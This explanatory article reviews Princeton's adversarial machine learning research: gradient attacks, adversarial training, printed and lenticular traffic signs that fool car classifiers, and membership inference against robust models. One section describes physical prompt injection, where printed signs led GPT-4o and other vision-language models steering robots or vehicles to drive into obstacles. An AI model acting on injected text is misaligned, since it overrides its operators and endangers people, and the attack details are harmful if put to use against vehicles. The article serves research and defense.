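# Princeton's adversarial machine learning research before language models, and what carried over to its jailbreak work

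## The Princeton group and the basics of attacking machine learning

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Much of the field grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that neural networks that classify photographs almost perfectly will often misclassify one after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers have since found weaknesses at every stage of developing and using a model, from the collection of its training data to its use by the public. The field now also covers jailbreaks, inputs that make an aligned model comply with requests it would normally refuse. An aligned model is a language model trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

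Prateek Mittal's security group at Princeton University has studied attacks on both image classifiers and language models. From 2018 to 2023 its members mostly attacked and defended image classifiers, beginning with printed signs that fool traffic-sign classifiers. In 2023 some of the same people produced a single image that jailbreaks aligned models. The group is therefore a useful case for studying how much of the work on language-model safety grew out of the work on images and how much only resembles it.

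### The group

Mittal came to machine learning from network security. He earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and was a postdoctoral fellow under Dawn Song at Berkeley before joining the Princeton faculty. The Blavatnik Awards named him a finalist in 2025, mainly for securing the certificates that let a browser check a website's identity, according to their profile *Prateek Mittal*. Princeton's technology-policy center, CITP, lists adversarial machine learning as one of his three current interests, along with privacy-enhancing technologies and Internet security.

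Arjun Bhagoji was a central figure of the early years. According to his curriculum vitae (Bhagoji, 2026), he was a doctoral student at Princeton from 2015 to 2020 and mentored Chawin Sitawarin, Liwei Song, Vikash Sehwag, Chong Xiang and Ashwinee Panda there, among others. He then spent more than four years at the University of Chicago and joined the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay, in February 2025. Sitawarin, an undergraduate, left in 2018 for a doctorate at Berkeley, then held a postdoctoral post at Meta and joined Google DeepMind in 2025. Song worked on privacy attacks, and the bibliography dblp lists him with Mittal on a 2022 paper about defending against one type of privacy attack. Sehwag, whose thesis dblp dates to 2023, went to Sony AI. Xiang finished in 2024 and joined NVIDIA in 2025, according to NVIDIA's page *Chong Xiang*.

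The remaining researchers were in the group during the years it turned toward language models. Saeed Mahloujifar finished a doctorate at the University of Virginia in 2020, was a postdoc with Mittal, and then moved to FAIR, Meta's research laboratory (*Saeed Mahloujifar*). Panda was a doctoral student at Princeton from 2020 to 2024 and then a postdoc at the University of Maryland (Panda, 2025). Xiangyu Qi finished a bachelor's degree at Zhejiang University in 2021 and came to Princeton, where Mittal and Peter Henderson jointly advised him. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, lists him at OpenAI, working on the robustness of language models. Tinghao Xie, Qi's regular co-author on backdoors, became a doctoral candidate in May 2024. Tong Wu began the doctorate in August 2021 and gives May 2026 as its end date.

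### How a gradient finds an adversarial example

A hypothetical classifier sorts gray pictures of road signs, 100 pixels by 100, into "stop" and "speed limit". Each of the 10,000 pixels has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the products. A positive total means "stop" and a negative total means "speed limit". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the total for one photograph of a stop sign is +2.

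An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. (This assumes every pixel has room to change that much.) The change is about eight of the 256 gray levels in an ordinary image file. Each pixel shifts the total by only 0.0003, but all 10,000 shift it the same way, so the total drops by 3, to −1, and the label becomes "speed limit". Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.03, a hundred times less. This is why networks that cope well with noise can still fail under attack.

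The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. In a deep network no single weight belongs to a pixel, so the attacker instead computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the model's error on the correct label (its "loss") rises as each pixel brightens. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights and lower the loss on fixed images. The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

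A gradient is accurate only close to the point where the attacker computed it, so one large step often misses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the allowed range of change after each one:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x(t), y)) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y the correct label, L the loss and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient. If a pixel's brightness has changed by more than a budget ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. It also keeps every brightness between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel can reach its limit in three steps, and the attack uses later steps to search among the images within the budget. Attackers usually repeat the run from several random starting points, since a single run can stop making progress.

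The budget is part of the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In the road-sign example, the attacker knows the weights, can change each pixel by 0.03 and wants any wrong label. The attack is white-box because the attacker knows the weights. A black-box attacker doesn't know them but can sometimes estimate the gradient by querying the model. In *Research Statement*, Bhagoji describes doing this with finite differences. The attacker queries the model with one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and divides the difference in output by the difference in brightness. For the road sign, this would take 20,000 queries per gradient. Bhagoji and his co-authors reduced the number by estimating along far fewer directions than there are pixels, and their targets included a commercial content-moderation model from Clarifai.

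Adversarial training is the most direct defense. Madry, Makelov, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the change δ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed images. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the weights on the results and repeats. With seven attack steps, each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Madry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Adversarial training raised the network's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified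 correctly under a stated attack, from 3.5% to 45.8% against PGD, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

### Three stages to attack

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, which change the inputs to a finished model. Poisoning attacks happen during training. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker alters a few training samples so that a trigger later forces a chosen output. For example, someone might add stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training set, all labeled "speed limit". The resulting model handles ordinary signs correctly, so its owner sees nothing wrong until the model encounters a sign with the sticker. Bhagoji also worked on a variant for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model together. In this variant, a few compromised participants send altered model updates, without needing to change the training data.

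Membership inference attacks the privacy of the people whose data trained a model, without altering the model's training or outputs. The attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training set, often by checking how confident the model is on it, since models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on. If the training set consists of patients with one disease, correctly guessing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

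The stages matter for evaluation because a defense at one stage does not guarantee protection at the others. Adversarial training, for instance, addresses only evasion, so its effect on membership inference must be measured separately.

### Why old attacks prove little

Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used. When PGD fails to fool a model on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the model's real robustness, and a better attack could lower it. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a proof rules out every attack in the threat model, is a lower bound, but proofs are hard to obtain and most defenses have none.

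An engineer might add a second network to the road-sign classifier, train it to recognize PGD images, and report that it catches 99% of them. That rate was measured against attacks that don't take the detector into account. An attacker who knows about the detector can add a term to the loss so that each gradient step pushes the image toward a different label and also makes the detector less likely to flag it. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. Cryptographers have expected designs to withstand similarly informed attackers since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

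Carlini and Wagner (2017) applied the standard to ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They distinguished attackers who do not know a detector is present, attackers who know its design but not its exact parameters, and attackers who know everything about it. They defeated all ten methods by building new loss functions. One of the ten came from Princeton, so by the end of 2017 the group had seen an adaptive attack work on its own defense. Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina and Mittal had proposed compressing images to their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, so that a classifier would rely less on the faint patterns attackers exploit.

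Some defenses appear robust only because they deprive attacks of useful gradients. Suppose the road-sign system rounds every brightness to one of ten levels before classifying. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is almost always zero and PGD makes no progress. The evaluator records high robust accuracy, although the classifier is as fragile as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine recent defenses relied on effects of this kind. To attack defenses like rounding, they ran the real function in the forward pass but substituted a smooth one when computing the gradient. For defenses that randomize the image, they averaged gradients over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was among the methods whose robustness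 did not depend on such effects, which helps explain why it became the usual baseline.

By 2020 most researchers knew they were supposed to test their defenses adaptively, but the defenses kept failing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though the inventors had tried adaptive attacks. Often the inventors had only tuned a standard attack, or had attacked a component that wasn't the one providing the protection. Tramèr and colleagues found no single recipe for a better evaluation. An evaluator has to work out why a particular defense might hold and design an attack that targets that reason. The quality of an evaluation therefore depends on how hard the defenders try to break their own defense.

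This doctrine came largely from outside Princeton. Carlini and Wagner developed the 2017 attacks at Berkeley, and the later papers added authors from MIT, Stanford, Google and Tübingen. Mittal's group adopted the doctrine and extended it to other kinds of attack. For example, Song reported in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* that defenses against membership inference were weaker against improved attacks than earlier papers had claimed.

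### What would count as a carryover

Shared authors, a reused method, or a statement by the authors could show that the group carried a habit from its image work into its language-model work.

Shared authorship is the easiest connection to check. Qi's publication list shows that he and Mittal worked on both the 2023 paper about backdoor defenses and the visual jailbreak paper. The jailbreak paper's other four authors did not work on the backdoor paper. The ties have also lasted, as Princeton University records 2025 papers by Mittal with Bhagoji, Sehwag, Panda, Wu and Xiang. But shared authorship shows only that the same person worked on both papers, and researchers bring habits from earlier work elsewhere. Wu had published on physical attacks against image classifiers in 2020, before coming to Princeton. Qi and Xie also wrote a backdoor paper, which appeared in 2022, without Mittal.

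A reused method is stronger evidence only if it began at Princeton. PGD began elsewhere, so a Princeton jailbreak that runs PGD on an image shows continuity with the field at large. A proof technique that the group invented for images and later applied to text would be much stronger evidence of continuity within the group.

Qi wrote during the third year of his doctorate that his recent work had "also expanded to explore" safety problems in AI alignment, and he listed his visual jailbreak work under both adversarial examples and alignment. This is good evidence of how he saw the connection, but weaker evidence that the earlier research led to the later work, since people tend to make their work look coherent on a personal research page.

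The rival explanation is that the whole field had these habits by 2023, and anyone with the same training would have carried them to language models. We can rule it out for a habit only if some part of that habit is particular to Princeton or if it appeared there first. Sitawarin's career shows how hard it can be to trace a habit to one place. He worked on the deceptive traffic signs as a Princeton undergraduate, then did his doctorate under Wagner at Berkeley and spent part of it at Google, hosted by Carlini. In 2025 he was a joint lead author, with Carlini among others, of *The Attacker Moves Second*, which uses adaptive attacks against language model defenses. Princeton may have given him the subject, but the insistence on adaptive attacks more likely came from Berkeley and Google.

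## 2018: printed signs that deceive traffic-sign classifiers

In early 2018 the Princeton group published two papers, both by Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, on using printed signs to deceive the traffic-sign classifiers in self-driving cars. *Rogue Signs* showed that changes to an ordinary logo or advertisement could make a classifier label it as a traffic sign. *DARTS*, short for "Deceiving Autonomous caRs with Toxic Signs", gave the full account and added an optical trick, black-box tests and an attack on a defended classifier.

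Someone attacking a car from the roadside controls only an object in front of the camera, not the image file that reaches the classifier. The camera records that object from changing distances and angles and in varying light. The faint pixel changes of a standard attack often lose their effect under these conditions.

The researchers built their own recognition system to attack. Its first stage traces the edges in a video frame and looks for circles. It crops each circle, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it to a neural network that classifies it as one of 43 types of German traffic sign. The network labeled 98.5% of its validation images correctly. Since most round objects on a street aren't traffic signs, the system discards any label the network gives with low confidence.

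### From image to poster

The attacker picks a starting image and a target label, such as "stop". An edge-finding program marks which pixels belong to the sign, because the attacker can change the sign but not the scenery behind it. The attacker then shrinks the image to 32 by 32 pixels and computes a change to this small version. Finally, the attacker enlarges the change to the original size, adds it to the original image and prints the result.

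Computing the change means solving this problem:

minimize over δ: c · (1/B) Σᵢ F(τᵢ(x + M·δ)) + max(‖δ‖, L)

Here x is the small starting image and δ is the change. The mask M is 1 on the sign and 0 elsewhere, so it confines the change to the sign. Each τᵢ is a random transformation of the picture, and B is the number of transformations, 128 in the standard setting. The function F measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label T:

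F(z) = max( highest score of any other label − score of T, −K )

The scores are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to confidences. If the target, "stop", scores 12 and the runner-up scores 9, F is −3 and the attack already works on that view. The optimizer keeps widening the lead until it reaches K, normally 100, because a narrow lead might disappear in a real photograph.

The last term limits how visible the change is. In the standard setting, ‖δ‖ adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, and c sets how much fooling the classifier matters relative to keeping the change inconspicuous. The penalty stays constant until ‖δ‖ exceeds L, so the optimization doesn't favor shrinking the change below L. This matters because a very faint change would disappear in printing.

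DARTS averages over random transformations of the image so that the printed sign still fools the classifier on the street. Anish Athalye and colleagues had introduced this method, called expectation over transformations, to make 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier from many angles. DARTS used three kinds of transformation: adding a constant to every pixel's brightness, changing the perspective as if the camera had moved, and resizing. Each sign took about a minute to compute.

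The transformations made the attack much more successful in a test on altered traffic signs. When Sitawarin and colleagues left the brightness and perspective changes out of the optimization, the attack succeeded on 31.89% of digital images but only 6.26% under random simulated conditions. With the changes included, the success rates were 54.34% and 36.65%.

The group also compared its method with a standard attack by Carlini and Wagner, using 1,000 small test images. In *Rogue Signs*, the standard attack lost about 90% of its successes under random transformations, while the new one lost 3.6%. For DARTS, the researchers retuned the standard attack to withstand the transformations better, and it then lost about half of its successes. The new method still did clearly better, but the first comparison had exaggerated its advantage.

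### Logos and blank signs

Most earlier attacks altered images of things the classifier was built to recognize, such as turning one traffic sign into another. DARTS could start from any round object. A network with 43 labels must assign one of them even to a company logo. Normally this does little harm, because the confidence is low and the label changes from frame to frame, so the system discards the object. The network labeled one unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59. After the attack, it labeled the logo "stop" with a confidence of 1.0, and the system accepted it.

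In a second version, the attacker starts with a blank orange, white or blue disc and chooses a shape, such as a heart or the words "Hello, World!". The optimizer can fill the shape with any colors, with no penalty for visibility, and the result resembles graffiti. The classifier labeled the blank discs confidently even before the attack, although the label depended on the angle and the light, so a confidence threshold alone would not have filtered them out.

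Other researchers had already created attacks that started from random noise, but only with digital images. DARTS mainly advanced the threat model. A defender who inspects every traffic sign for tampering would miss an attack hidden in an advertisement.

### A sign that changes with the viewing angle

The other new attack uses lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards whose picture changes when you tilt them. The attacker cuts two images into thin strips, alternates the strips and covers them with a sheet of ridged lenses. Each strip is half as wide as a lens, so the viewing angle determines which of the two images is visible. If the driver and the car's camera are at sufficiently different angles to the sign, the driver might see "no passing" while the camera records "speed limit 60".

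This attack needs no gradient and no knowledge of the classifier. The classifier correctly labels the image it receives, so adversarial training does not help.

Sitawarin and colleagues required the two viewers' angles to differ by between a quarter and a half of the lens's full angle of observation, so that the viewers would see different images. Their lenses had a full angle of about 50 degrees, so the difference had to be between 12.5 and 25 degrees. They put three signs on an indoor surface and photographed them with a phone from 1.9 meters away, at viewing angles of 8, 25 and 33 degrees. The photographs at 25 and 33 degrees should match, because those angles differ by only 8 degrees. The photograph at 8 degrees should show a different image from the other two, because its angle differs from theirs by 17 degrees and by 25 degrees, which is exactly the upper limit. All three signs behaved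 as predicted.

The condition is much harder to meet on a road. Suppose the sign is at the driver's eye level, as the paper suggests, and the camera is a meter higher or lower. The driver's and camera's viewing angles then differ by 12.5 degrees only when the car is about 4.5 meters away. At 25 meters, they differ by little more than 2 degrees. An attacker might be able to tilt the sign so that the image switches within that narrow gap, but the researchers did not try this on a road.

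### What the success rates count

The researchers made 140 altered logos by modifying each of 7 originals to target 20 different labels. The classifier assigned the target label to 120 of them (85.71%) as digital images. The researchers then applied ten random transformations to each altered logo, and the classifier assigned the target label to 65.07% of the resulting images.

For the road test, the researchers chose two signs of each type that had done well in simulation, printed them 30 inches wide and attached them to a pole. A car with a camera behind its windshield approached from about 25 meters away at 16 km/h, and the system classified every fifth frame. The drive-by success rate is the share of frames with a detected sign in which the system assigned the target label.

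| Starting image | Drive-by, white-box (average of two signs) | Digital, black-box (all signs) | Drive-by, black-box (best sign only) | Digital, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | 92.82% | 7.14% | 96.68% | 2.53% |
| Logo | 52.50% | 14.28% | 32.73% | 11.42% |
| Blank sign | 96.51% | 3.33% | 97.71% | 6.67% |

The drive-by percentages rest on little data. Covering 25 meters at that speed takes less than six seconds and yields about 34 classified frames. With two signs and three runs each, a white-box figure is based on at most about 200 frames, many of them nearly identical. The figures show how steadily a few hand-picked signs worked during an approach, not what share of all such signs would work. Picking the best signs is realistic, since an attacker would do the same, but two signs per type are too few to explain why logos did worse. Sitawarin and colleagues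 suspected that one logo had a difficult target label.

For the black-box test, the researchers ran the same videos through a second network with a different design but the same training data. The attack on blank signs looks slightly more successful here than in the white-box test because the black-box figure covers only the better of the two signs. Of all 180 signs made from blanks, only 6 fooled the second network as digital images. An attacker who couldn't test signs on the target system might not know which ones to print.

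Adversarial training reduced the attack's digital success rate from 54.34% to 2.53% for altered traffic signs, and from 85.71% to 11.42% for logos. Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that attacks starting outside the training data expose a weakness in the defense. They tested the defense against an informed attacker by using the defended network's own weights to compute the attack. But they had trained the network on single-step attacks, which take one large gradient step, because their own signs took too long to compute for use in training. They also tried the stronger multi-step method of Madry and colleagues, which failed to converge on their enlarged training set. It converged on the ordinary training set, but the resulting network resisted altered signs less well than the one trained on single-step attacks.

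A result in the paper's appendix also weakens the conclusion. When the researchers attacked the defended network with small test images of ordinary traffic signs, they succeeded 36.35% of the time, about three times the rate for logos. This test left out the masking and enlarging steps, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the defense's apparent strength against altered traffic signs depended heavily on which sign images they used.

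### Stickers on a stop sign

Another team was working on the same problem at the same time. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign. Their model classified the sign as "speed limit 45" in every photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car.

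Their objective also has a mask, a penalty on the size of the change and an average over viewing conditions. The average covers simulated changes as well as real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, because they believed simulation alone could miss physical effects. They also added a penalty for colors a printer can't reproduce. DARTS takes less work to carry out because it needs only one starting picture, which can even be a drawing.

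The evaluations differed too. Eykholt and colleagues tested only white-box attacks and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they cropped more loosely and at random, the same sticker design produced the target label about 70% of the time. The Princeton system found signs automatically, but it used a simple circle detector, so an attacker could pass this step with any round sign.

Much of the DARTS method therefore also appeared in other groups' work. The averaging came from Athalye and colleagues, the function F from Carlini and Wagner, and another group independently applied a similar method to road signs. The Princeton group contributed the use of logos and the lenticular sign.

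Neither team had to fool a modern neural-network detector, which finds and labels objects in one process. Lu and colleagues had raised this objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They soon fooled such a detector themselves, as Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner recount in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), but they needed large, conspicuous changes to the sign.

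### Tests on commercial cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), engineers at the automotive supplier Harman, applied a modified version of the DARTS method to a production car. DARTS simulated changes in light by adding the same amount to every pixel, which they considered unrealistic, so they scaled the brightness instead. They also drew new random transformations at every step, rather than fixing them at the start as DARTS did, and restricted their changes to the signs to shades of gray so that they would look like wear.

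The engineers couldn't see inside the car's system, so they used a separate classifier to guess which signs would fool it. They displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from different angles and tested the photographs on the classifier. They then printed a small selection of the best and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h. They counted a sign as successful if the car read the false speed limit or if its sign-recognition system froze for about a minute. About 40% of the printed signs worked, and they did so on almost every lap. The DARTS approach can therefore work on a real product, but only after heavy filtering.

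An attacker may not need an optimizer. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes using a lottery advertisement to attack the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera. The researchers changed one of the winning numbers from 35 to 30, and the camera misclassified it as a speed limit. Like the Princeton logos, the advertisement gave drivers no reason to suspect that it contained a false sign.

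Attacks rarely succeeded in a broader test by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a stop sign or a speed-limit sign from a car, and tried them on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed every time. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, worked on all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' black-box tests.

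Wang and colleagues found one likely reason. Three of the four cars stored a sign after seeing it for as little as one second and kept it until they had passed its location. An attacker can therefore make a false sign appear by fooling the car once, but has to fool it for the whole approach to hide a real one.

Wang and colleagues estimate an attack's overall chance of success from m, the number of periods in the approach that are each long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and f, the probability that the attack succeeds in each period. The estimate is fᵐ for hiding a sign and 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ for making one appear. With five periods and f at 50%, an attack that hides a sign succeeds about 3% of the time, and one that makes a sign appear succeeds about 97% of the time.

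This matters for DARTS because its logos and blank signs make a false traffic sign appear. By this formula, a logo that fooled a car only half the time, as the Princeton logos did in the drive-by test, would almost always be stored in the car's memory. But the formula treats the periods as independent, and a sign that fails at one distance may well fail at the next. Wang and colleagues also tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their tests don't confirm the calculated advantage for false signs.

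### Signs that give instructions

Some experimental cars, drones and robots now use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text. These models can read text in images, so an attacker can attack them by writing an instruction on a sign.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked systems built on two such models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL. They used an automatic search to find wording and an appearance for each sign that would work across many images of a scene. The attacker could query the model and knew its task and standing instructions, but did not have its weights. Having the weights gave no significant advantage.

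In one experiment, the researchers placed an obstacle in front of a small robotic vehicle. GPT-4o ordered the vehicle to drive on in 87.76% of tests when a printed sign on the obstacle said to proceed, in 92.50% when the sign was beside the obstacle, and in 4.28% when there was no sign. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 54.29%, 42.14% and 17.40%. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

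Both wording and appearance mattered. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, badly chosen words in optimized colors worked 6.30% of the time, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked 25.50% of the time, and optimizing both raised the rate to 72.75%. The signs also worked on images that the search had not used. DARTS had sought the same kind of generalization by averaging over random transformations.

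These attacks share the DARTS threat model, in which the attacker controls an object in the scene rather than the image file, but the model makes a different kind of error. The altered logos in DARTS made a classifier misidentify what was in front of it, and the Princeton group's 2023 image that jailbreaks aligned models also relies on pixel patterns. In *CHAI*, the model reads the sign correctly but wrongly acts on it. The lenticular sign is the closest match in DARTS because the system also correctly identifies what the camera records.

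Later work has made the attack more practical and examined why it succeeds. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes printed text meant to work even when the attacker doesn't know what the user has asked. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed notes with 20 different texts in front of a sorting robot. Some imitated ordinary signs, while others redefined the task or claimed authority. The robot's model almost never went wrong unless its written reasoning mentioned the note, but it often mentioned a note without following it. Models differed in how often they detected the text and how often they followed it. A defense can therefore hide text from the model or teach the model not to follow it. The researchers tested both, along with a second verification step.

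## 2019 to 2021: robust models that leak their training data

Adversarial training blocked most of the Princeton group's altered traffic signs but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that it could also weaken the privacy of people whose data trained the model. In most of their tests, robust models were more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training set. Reza Shokri, of the National University of Singapore, had led the 2017 work that brought this attack to machine learning classifiers.

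### Why stability gives members away

Robust training aims to keep a model's answer stable under small changes to any input. It can enforce this only for the training images, and the stability often doesn't carry over to new ones. Under a PGD attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled 96% of its training images but only 47% of its test images. Without the attack, it correctly labeled almost 100% of the training images and 87% of the test images. An image that the model still labels correctly under attack is therefore more likely to come from the training set.

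Suppose a robust classifier labels two photographs "stop", each with a confidence of 0.98. An attacker runs PGD on both, with the same perturbation limit used in training, and the confidence in "stop" falls to 0.91 for the first and 0.30 for the second. With a threshold of 0.6, the attacker guesses that the first photograph was in the training set and the second was not.

Now suppose the attacker tries this on 100 training photographs and 100 others, and 90 of the training photographs but only 45 of the others stay above the threshold. The attacker is right about 90 members and 55 non-members, an accuracy of 72.5%. Random guessing would give 50%, so Song and colleagues also report an "advantage" that starts from zero:

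advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 50%) = share of members above the threshold − share of non-members above it

The advantage here is 45%. The same method works poorly on an ordinary classifier, because PGD pushes its confidence close to zero on both members and non-members.

Robust training also gives each training image more influence over the model. Song and colleagues tested this on 60 CIFAR-10 training images. They removed ten at a time, one per class, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence on the removed images changed. The changes were larger for the robust model than for the ordinary one.

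### Six defenses on three datasets

The simplest attack in the study applies a threshold to the model's confidence on the unaltered image. Song and colleagues added two more, one of which uses the confidence after PGD, as in the example. The other targets verifiable defenses, which compute a limit on how much any change within the budget could harm a prediction. The attacker computes the same limit and guesses "member" if the lowest confidence possible within that limit is still high.

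The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the defense and its budget, and justified this with Kerckhoffs's principle. A rough idea of the budget turned out to be enough. To estimate the worst case, they also picked the threshold that gave the attack the highest accuracy on the target model. A real attacker would have to set the threshold using a shadow model, a stand-in trained on similar data, for which the attacker knows which examples were used in training.

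They tested PGD adversarial training and two variants. Distributional training replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on the size of the change, and difference-based training penalizes any difference between the model's outputs for an image and its altered version. The three verifiable defenses differ in how they compute the limit. Interval bound propagation, for example, passes a range of possible values for each pixel through the network.

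The datasets were Yale Face (2,414 pictures of 38 people under different lighting), Fashion-MNIST (70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of the best threshold attack in each case.

| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.85% | 57.12% | 57.43% |
| PGD adversarial training | 68.83% | 64.49% | 75.67% |
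| Distributional | 64.07% | 59.49% | 67.16% |
| Difference-based | 65.59% | 58.83% | 67.08% |
| Verifiable: duality | 64.48% | 50.58% | not tested |
| Verifiable: abstract interpretation | 67.05% | 50.79% | not tested |
| Verifiable: interval bound propagation | 76.05% | 52.67% | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training raised the attacker's advantage from about 15% to 51%. The advantage also rose on non-image data, from about 11% to 20% for smartphone sensor readings of people walking, sitting or lying down.

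Song and colleagues concluded that all six methods increase the risk, but on Fashion-MNIST the verifiable defenses leaked less than ordinary training. They attributed this to poor fit, since the models correctly labeled only 75% to 90% of their training images. A model that fits its training images poorly leaks little about them. To check this, they applied the duality-based defense to a fifth of CIFAR-10, which a small network could fit. Attack accuracy was 71.50% on the ordinary model and up to 78.50% on the defended ones. The conclusion therefore applies to robust models that fit their training data.

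### What makes the leak larger

Song and colleagues traced the size of the leak to three properties of the model. The most direct is robustness generalization, or how well a model's robustness on training images extends to new ones. They trained CIFAR-10 models on adversarial versions of none, half, three quarters or all of the training images. As that share increased, the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images widened from zero to 49 percentage points, and attack accuracy rose from 57.43% to 67.20%, 72.22% and 75.67%.

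A larger perturbation budget also increased the leak. Attack accuracy was 66.54% with a budget of 2/255, 72.43% with 4/255 and 75.67% with 8/255. A larger budget requires the model to stay stable over a larger area around each training image, and this stability is harder to achieve around images it has never seen.

Model capacity matters because robust training in effect adds many extra training points around each image, and a small network can't fit them all. As Song and colleagues widened the network, it fitted more of these points and leaked more. A network twice the base width was enough for a perturbation budget of 2/255, but 8/255 required eight times the base width. With verifiable defenses, the trend eventually reversed because the computed limits become too loose in very large networks.

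These results suggest that better generalization would reduce the leak. Adding a loss term that aligned the model's outputs on clean and altered images cut attack accuracy on Yale Face from 68.83% to 63.14%. On Fashion-MNIST, it cut attack accuracy from 64.49% to 51.49%, but test accuracy also fell by about four points. Song and colleagues left open whether robustness and privacy must conflict.

In reply, Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that robust models need not leak more than standard ones. For a linear classifier on simple normally distributed data, adversarial training can either widen or narrow the gap between training and test loss, depending on the perturbation budget and the number of training examples. A narrower gap leaves the attacker less to exploit. The proof gives little indication of how often adversarial training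 narrows the gap for large image classifiers, and in Hayes's basic CIFAR-10 comparison, the robust models still leaked more.

### Simple attacks on privacy defenses

By 2021 two defenses designed specifically against membership inference seemed almost perfect, because their inventors reported attack accuracies close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve. Song and Mittal suspected that the attacks used in those tests were too weak. The inventors had trained neural networks to tell members of the training set from non-members, and a badly tuned network makes a defense look strong. Song and Mittal instead used simple calculations on the model's output, which require setting only a threshold.

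One candidate was entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its confidence in one label. But entropy takes no account of whether that label is correct. Their modified entropy does:

M(x, y) = −(1 − p_y) · log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i · log(1 − p_i)

Here y is the correct label and p_i is the model's confidence in label i. Suppose a classifier assigns confidence 0.90 to "stop" and 0.05 each to "yield" and "speed limit". The ordinary entropy is 0.39 whatever the sign is. The modified entropy is 0.016 if it is a stop sign and 4.92 if it is a speed-limit sign. The attacker guesses "member" when the modified entropy is low.

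Song and Mittal also set a separate threshold for each class, since a model can be more confident about some classes than others. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, this raised the accuracy of the confidence attack on an undefended model from 64.7% to 67.8%.

They then retested the two defenses. Adversarial regularization trains a classifier alongside a membership attack and penalizes the classifier when the attack succeeds. Its inventors had reported attack accuracies of 51.6% on shopping records and 51.0% on Texas100, but the simple attacks reached 59.5% and 58.6%. Stopping ordinary training early, at about the same test accuracy, held the attacks to 59.2% and 59.5%, so the defense added almost no protection beyond early stopping.

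MemGuard adds noise to a trained model's outputs to confuse an attack network, without changing the predicted label. On Texas100, the reported attack accuracy was 50.3%. Song and Mittal reached 74.2% by guessing that a record was in the training data whenever the model labeled it correctly. This worked because the model correctly labeled nearly all of its training records but only 52% of the others. MemGuard cannot stop this attack because it leaves those labels unchanged.

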